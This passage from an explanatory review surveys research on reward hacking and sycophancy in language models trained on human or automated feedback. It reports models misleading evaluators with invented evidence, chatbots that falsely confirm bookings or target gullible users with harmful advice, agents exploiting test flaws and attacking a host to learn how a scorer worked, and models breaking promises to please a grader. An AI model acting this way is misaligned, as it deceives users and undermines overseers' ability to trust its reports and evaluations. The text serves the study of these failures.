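where r is the reward model's score, the probabilities are those of writing that summary after and before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a summary 1,000 times as likely, for example, the penalty is β × ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9β. The penalty keeps the summaries close to the kind that the reward model has learned to judge.

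Stiennon and colleagues then varied the strength of the penalty. As they weakened it, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries contained strange features such as triple question marks and misspelt pleas for help, which the reward model scored highly.

Lambert, who teaches a course on training with human feedback, describes a common pattern in which the reward rises throughout training, but results on separate evaluations peak and then get worse. He cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that expressed the pattern as scaling laws.

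In Stiennon's experiment, people could still see that the summaries had become worse, so the reward model was predicting their judgements wrongly. New comparisons could fix this. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue points out that the experiment used human ratings to measure quality, so it couldn't detect summaries that people wrongly liked. Detecting those requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same raters.

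### Judging answers before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers for this reason. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote computer programs. Each model had about seven billion parameters, and the researchers compared its outputs before and after reinforcement learning.

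The researchers tried two reward models for the questions, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This roughly imitated a human evaluator, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

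The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know which version of the model had produced each output.

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
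| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, and with the general reward model, accuracy fell by 1.8 points. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had picked between the two answers at random. They didn't seem to be making less effort, since they used the full three minutes for answers from both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds instead of 540).

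The trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and avoided obvious errors. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's programs often failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct outputs instead, accuracy improved, and the model's remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

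Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models for the question task were given the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so they could not check whether an answer was right.

The model that wrote the answers also saw very little of each story, because the code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. According to a check with GPT-4o, the shortened text was not enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. In the critics' re-run, the trained models each gave one letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. If neither model has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, training can make arguments more persuasive but can't do much to improve accuracy.

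Chandna and colleagues repeated the computer part of one question-answering experiment with a newer model, the full stories and some other changes. The reward rose again, but this time accuracy rose with it, from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling as the reward rose, as it had originally. This weakens their claim that the missing text caused the whole effect, and shows that the original result depended on details of the experiment.

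They examined the programming task less closely, but found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They did not repeat the human study for either task.

The table is therefore still good evidence that people can become worse at judging a model's outputs after the model is trained, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training causes this. According to Wen's first author, the judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Real raters sometimes lack the information they need, as in the theory of evaluators who see only part of a system's work, but they rarely judge answers about a story that neither they nor the system has read.

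Wen and colleagues also tested a probe of the model's internal activations. In an earlier study, this kind of probe detected faulty programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to insert vulnerabilities. The probe did little better than guessing on the faulty programs from Wen's model. That model was rewarded for passing easy tests, so it may have written bad programs without representing them as bad, which would have left the probe nothing to detect.

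### Users who reward bad advice

Paid raters usually follow instructions and have no personal stake in an answer, but companies can also train chatbots on feedback from their own users, such as a thumbs up or down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They simulated the users with language models and trained the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the conversations that these users rated highest and lowest.

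In one setting, the chatbot tried to book tickets, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to encourage a harmful habit when users wanted approval for it, leave out the risks when users asked whether to try something risky, and agree with users' extreme political opinions. The original model had rarely done any of these things, but the chatbot began doing them within a few rounds of training.

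At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. For the conversations about habits, the researchers then made only 2% of users reward it, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received notes about each user's character. It learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to treat the others normally. In one case, two users sent the same message about losing their temper at work and at home. The chatbot helped the user described as independent look for the causes of his anger, but told the user described as gullible that his staff and family were to blame.

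This rule depends on the evaluator as well as the request, so it is closer to a rule about people than anything the robot hand needed. But a chatbot could learn it just by associating the word "gullible" with agreement. In follow-up experiments where half the users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot seemed to learn similar distinctions from arbitrary traits unrelated to being easy to influence, so it only needed to predict which trait went with a good rating.

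The researchers also gave chatbots a hidden space to reason in before answering. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation. More often, the chatbots rationalised the rewarded answer as the right one. Someone reading this would not always have spotted the problem, because the reasoning could look like a sincere defence of bad advice.

Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and started discouraging users from booking at all. That behaviour is harder for a filter to catch because each message can look like reasonable advice.

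Standard tests also missed most of the change. Models trained on user feedback often scored about the same on toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as before. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful encouragement, the scores didn't change at all. A test that gives the model no information about the user contains nothing to trigger the behaviour. Even if testers drew 100 conversations at random from the training setting, there would be a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) that none involved a user from the 2%.

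The main weakness of this experiment is that a language model decided what users would reward. Williams and colleagues consider the feedback realistic for some minorities of users, and their results require only a small minority to give it. Real users may give less consistent signals, which would make them harder for the system to identify. Paid raters should be harder still to target individually, because the system usually has no information about who will rate its answer, though it doesn't need that information to use a trick that works on most raters.

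### From one exploit to others

A system that learns to exploit one kind of mistake might learn something narrow, such as "claim that the booking succeeded", or something broad, such as "give whatever answer will score well". Researchers test which it has learned by training a model on some tasks with flawed scoring, then observing it on others. Getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend is called reward hacking.

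An early test used GPT-3.5 Turbo and eight sets of multiple-choice problems. In the four training sets, the model could score well by telling people what they wanted to hear. For example, when a person asks about an event they didn't fully see, the model scores by giving the answer that matches their mistaken belief. A human simulator would give that answer, while a direct translator would say what actually happened. The other four sets offered more serious ways to cheat, such as choosing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

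For 15 rounds, the model wrote five answers to each problem and trained on the one with the highest score. It then cheated 2.6 times as often on the four sets it hadn't trained on. The increase ranged from 1 percentage point in a task about managing emails to 19 points in the task about choosing code. In its private reasoning, the model also more often considered the other person's beliefs and how its answer would be scored. In this case, training did strengthen reasoning about evaluators, although the researchers had chosen problems that reward such reasoning and had given the model space to write it out.

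*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to find flaws in a scoring system and another, the auditor, to detect when the first does this. Training a model only to exploit flawed scores for code raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of exploiting code scores, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

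The auditor's skill did not carry over so easily. After learning to detect sycophancy, it could also detect padding fairly well, and vice versa, scoring 0.75 to 0.77 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. It scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when it was trained on either of these and tested on exploits in code, or the reverse. The paper attributes this to differences in how the model represents the exploits internally. If so, a model can learn to exploit many kinds of scoring without any internal sign common to all of them that a detector could use.

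More serious behaviour has usually been rare. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and others trained models on a series of tasks that progressed from flattery to worse kinds of cheating, to see whether the models would then tamper with their own rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats this study as direct evidence that flawed evaluators can teach a model to exploit rewards in general. Williams and colleagues point out that the tasks were designed for the purpose and that tampering was very rare.

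In November 2025, MacDiarmid and others reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to exploit their training tasks also behaved badly in unrelated situations. The bad behaviour spread less when the training prompts presented the exploits as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly found that misaligned behaviour increased at about the time a model began to exploit its rewards, and did not increase in models that never learned to do so. With inoculation prompts, models that exploited their rewards scored about the same on misalignment as models that didn't.

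The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model on artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when questioned directly, under adversarial prompting and in debate. But, as the paper's full title states, this did not prevent the misalignment from spreading.

These results suggest that the spread depends on how a model interprets its own behaviour while it is being rewarded. If a model cheats without permission, it may learn to act like the kind of character who cheats, which may not happen if the cheating is allowed. This explanation differs from one based on a growing ability to predict evaluators, and is closer to Clymer's finding that reward models had learned to recognise a familiar persona. The experiments can't rule out that both happen.

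Inoculation may also hide bad behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that after common remedies, a model can still behave badly when the prompt contains particular cues. Such a model would pass many tests, as did the chatbot that manipulated only 2% of users.

### Why chatbots don't offer bribes

None of these studies reports a system offering its raters money or threatening them. Commenters on the LessWrong dialogue disagree about why. One of them asked GPT-4 how a system might get better ratings, and incentives for mislabelling were seventh on its list of eight suggestions.

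One side argues that pretraining and the penalty for moving away from the starting model make a language model unlikely to manipulate its raters. In this account, the model gets most of its abilities from predicting human text, and human feedback changes its behaviour only slightly. Offering a rater money would be so unusual for the starting model that the penalty would outweigh the gain. Reinforcement learning also strengthens behaviour that has earned rewards, without making the model search for every possible way to get more. A commenter on this side thinks the robot hand is a poor guide to chatbots because it learned from scratch, with no human behaviour to start from.

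The other side's explanation, suggested by the Boy Scouts exercise, is that tricks work better than threats or empty promises because raters know a chatbot is unlikely to hurt or pay them. These commenters take the bribe in Christiano's video to stand for less obvious ways of exploiting raters. They add that text about threats and promises is common on the internet, so staying close to a model of internet text might not rule out such threats and promises.

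An example shows how the two explanations fit together. Under the penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives an ordinary answer 95% of the time, a confident false claim 5% of the time, and a bribe once in a billion answers. Suppose also that, compared with the ordinary answer, the false claim scores one point more and the bribe two points more.

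| Strength of penalty (β) | Ordinary answer | False claim | Bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72% | 28% | 1 in 24 million |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 99.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | Almost never | 9% | 91% |

A strong penalty almost eliminates bribes but still lets false claims become more than five times as common. With a weaker penalty, false claims dominate, and bribes become the most common output only when the penalty is very weak. If the starting model offered a bribe once in 100,000 answers instead of once in a billion, bribes would make up about 81% of outputs at β = 0.1. The objection about internet text therefore matters, but it depends on how often the starting model would offer a bribe in answer to an ordinary request, which is probably much less often than people write about bribery.

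The example also assumes that bribes raise the score. If raters ignore empty promises, bribes don't become more common, however weak the penalty is. Training may also never find the best policy. If a model offers a bribe in one of every billion answers, the chance that it offers any in a million answers is only about 0.1%, so there would usually be no bribes to reward.

The studies give each side some support. Stiennon's results fit the argument about staying close to the starting model, since optimisation improved the summaries only up to a point, then made them worse. However, Williams's chatbot had both pretraining and safety training, and still learned to deceive and manipulate users within a few rounds. Pretraining may make literal bribes unlikely, but it doesn't prevent a model from exploiting people through what looks like ordinary conversation.

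The false booking confirmations and fake grasps support the view that trickery is what works, as do the invented statistics, if Wen's results hold up. Williams's experiment also suggests an inducement that the argument overlooks. A chatbot can give users immediate approval, though not money, and some of the simulated users rewarded it for that. This isn't quite bribery, because the users seemed sincerely pleased.

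One commenter thinks that neither side's argument means much without numbers. Everyone agrees that models sometimes exploit raters, but they dispute how often and how badly. An experiment could provide some numbers by letting a model make small real payments to its raters and varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model paid bribes as soon as it could, even under a strong penalty, that would mean bribes have been absent so far because empty promises don't work. If it paid them only under a weak penalty, the better explanation would be that the penalty has kept models close to where they started.

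Bribes are also easier to detect than deception. A developer who reads a chatbot's answers will recognise an offer of money at once and can penalise it, but spotting an invented quotation requires checking the source, and a rater with three minutes may not have time.

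## Deployed systems trained on human approval

In the laboratory studies of misled raters, researchers chose the tasks and sometimes simulated the raters. Released chatbots have learned from the approval of real crowd workers and users, and their best-documented fault is sycophancy. A label predictor would learn to agree with raters who like agreement, but a system could also pick up an agreeable manner without predicting anyone's ratings.

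### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time when a user questioned its correct answers. Llama 2's accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

To see whether ratings could have taught this behaviour, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train chatbots. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer people had preferred. It predicted correctly for 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. All else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more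 than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers.

Training can magnify a small preference. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 56% of the time. The usual reward model scores it ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24 points higher. If training penalises moving away from the starting model with weight β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.24/0.1) ≈ 11, so an answer that started with a probability of 50% ends at about 92%.

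According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. This condition doesn't always hold. When Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2's reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers, stronger selection reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. However, two kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

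Another test in the same study compared agreement with correction on 266 common misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

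These workers may not have held the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. When they chose the sycophantic answer, it was probably because its argument convinced them, which makes them deceived labellers rather than flattered ones. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by selecting each sycophantic answer as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

The researchers also started the conversation with an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers. The reward model then favoured truthful answers more strongly, although its weights hadn't changed, so it must already have had some information about truth that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect.

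### When agreement is right

Many measurements of sycophancy don't distinguish agreeing with a user who is wrong from agreeing with one who is right, which isn't a fault. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticises the field for using the term inconsistently, and notes that one pair of researchers replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

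Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took account of whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user. They had first checked a version of this judge against people's labels, and it matched the majority label on 92% of 299 examples. They applied the judge to HH-RLHF, to votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

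| Dataset | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When there was no tie, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That conclusion fits HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that the judge considered invalid.

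Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, while the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF only imagined having asked the questions. A reward model trained on either dataset learns how people respond in the role that dataset gave them. Even where raters agree for good reasons, a learner may learn the simpler rule that agreement earns approval, because most of the data fits it.

Researchers can also identify unwarranted agreement by presenting models with both sides of the same dispute. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. The two users can't both be wholly in the right, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's view of who was.

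### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

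The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting can make a flattering answer score higher than a frank one. Suppose the flattering answer scores 1 point lower on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points lower overall. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, it scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points higher.

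OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was badly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward signal. The experts instead judged the model against OpenAI's written behaviour guidelines, which discourage sycophancy.

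*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may enjoy praise for a bad plan and regret the plan a month later, but the thumbs-up records only the first reaction.

The episode is good evidence that a change in training can make a released system much more sycophantic, and OpenAI thinks user ratings probably contributed. It is weaker evidence about the rule the model learned. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish the effect of each. A general tendency to agree would also have earned more approval, even if the model couldn't predict a particular user's rating. Such a tendency would have earned more approval from the simulated users in Williams's study too, but that chatbot learned to treat different users differently.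 OpenAI did not report this behaviour in its model.

### Reasoning about the grader

More direct evidence that models represent their evaluators comes from tasks such as programming, where an automated grader usually assigns the score. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by OpenAI, describes a stage in the training of its reasoning model o3 before any safety training. During this stage, the model's written reasoning increasingly mentioned how a task might be scored or monitored. In one set of tests, the share of samples in which it said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

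Such reasoning seems to be rare in ordinary conversations. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. But a model can take its grader into account without writing this down, so the figure may be too low. The researchers also found it hard to tell from the written reasoning why a model had misbehaved.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that cheating made one of its main measurements unreliable. The measurement is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The model exploited flaws in the tests, in one case to obtain information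 about hidden checks, and METR also saw it reasoning about the evaluation environment.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They expected the scorer to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented this check.

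Like the robot hand, a model can exploit a test without representing its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post to a study of OpenAI's models, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit. To separate habit from reasoning about the grader, the study itself, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), changed what models believed about the grader. Two copies of the same model were trained on invented articles and memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

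Both copies then took a programming test in which the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it. With a version of o3 from late in this stage of training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

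This is close to a direct test of Christiano's contrast, because what the model believed the grader would reward conflicted with what it believed the developers wanted. The late version mostly followed the grader. But these versions had no safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. The researchers also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

A system that acts on its beliefs about an evaluator could do the same when the evaluator is a person, and those beliefs could be just as mistaken as the agents' beliefs about the scorer. In training on human feedback, the immediate grader is usually also a program, the reward model. But people are harder to predict exactly than programs, because they have no code to inspect and may judge the same answer differently on another day. A chatbot in an ordinary conversation also has fewer signs of how anyone will score its answer than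 a programming agent has. Learning to reason about automated tests may therefore be easier than learning to reason about raters.

### Three explanations of flattery

Chatbots might flatter people because they have learned to predict what raters will approve of, because ratings have taught them an agreeable style, or because they imitate agreeable text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues for imitation. It measures sycophancy in open models, including SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu, at successive stages of training, and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training, while models are learning from general text and example answers. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

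The evidence on sycophancy in models that have only learned to predict text is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that one research team found it in such models, but a later attempt to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models failed. OpenAI says it takes example answers for training from people and from existing models. If ratings made an existing model agreeable, a new model could learn to be agreeable by copying its answers. Sycophancy that appears before preference training may therefore still come partly from human approval.

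To test how scoring can teach a style, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using scoring rules that a language model had written for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the rules rewarded answers that validated the user's views, so the model could learn to agree without representing the judge. For every value, rules that emphasised it produced more unwarranted agreement than rules that emphasised its opposite, though the average difference was only 3 percentage points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

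A system that had learned to predict raters should adapt to the person it is talking to. Putting a short profile of the user just before the question increased unwarranted agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were using information about the user.

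But a model could use the profile only to work out the user's opinion and then agree with it, without predicting how the user would rate the answer. Long conversations involving a different person also raised unwarranted agreement, by around 2 points, while a long exchange about maths, science and programming slightly reduced it. This looks more like a general tendency to agree in personal conversation than a precise prediction of what one user will approve of.

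In conversation, a learned style explains most of the evidence with the fewest assumptions, and imitation helps explain why it appears so early. The case that systems learn a model of the evaluator is much stronger in programming. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a single system may rely on rough rules about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. Their method could test this for flattery by giving two copies of a chatbot opposite beliefs about whether raters reward agreement or correction, and telling each copy that users want the opposite of what it thinks raters reward. A chatbot with only an agreeable style should flatter people about equally often under either belief.
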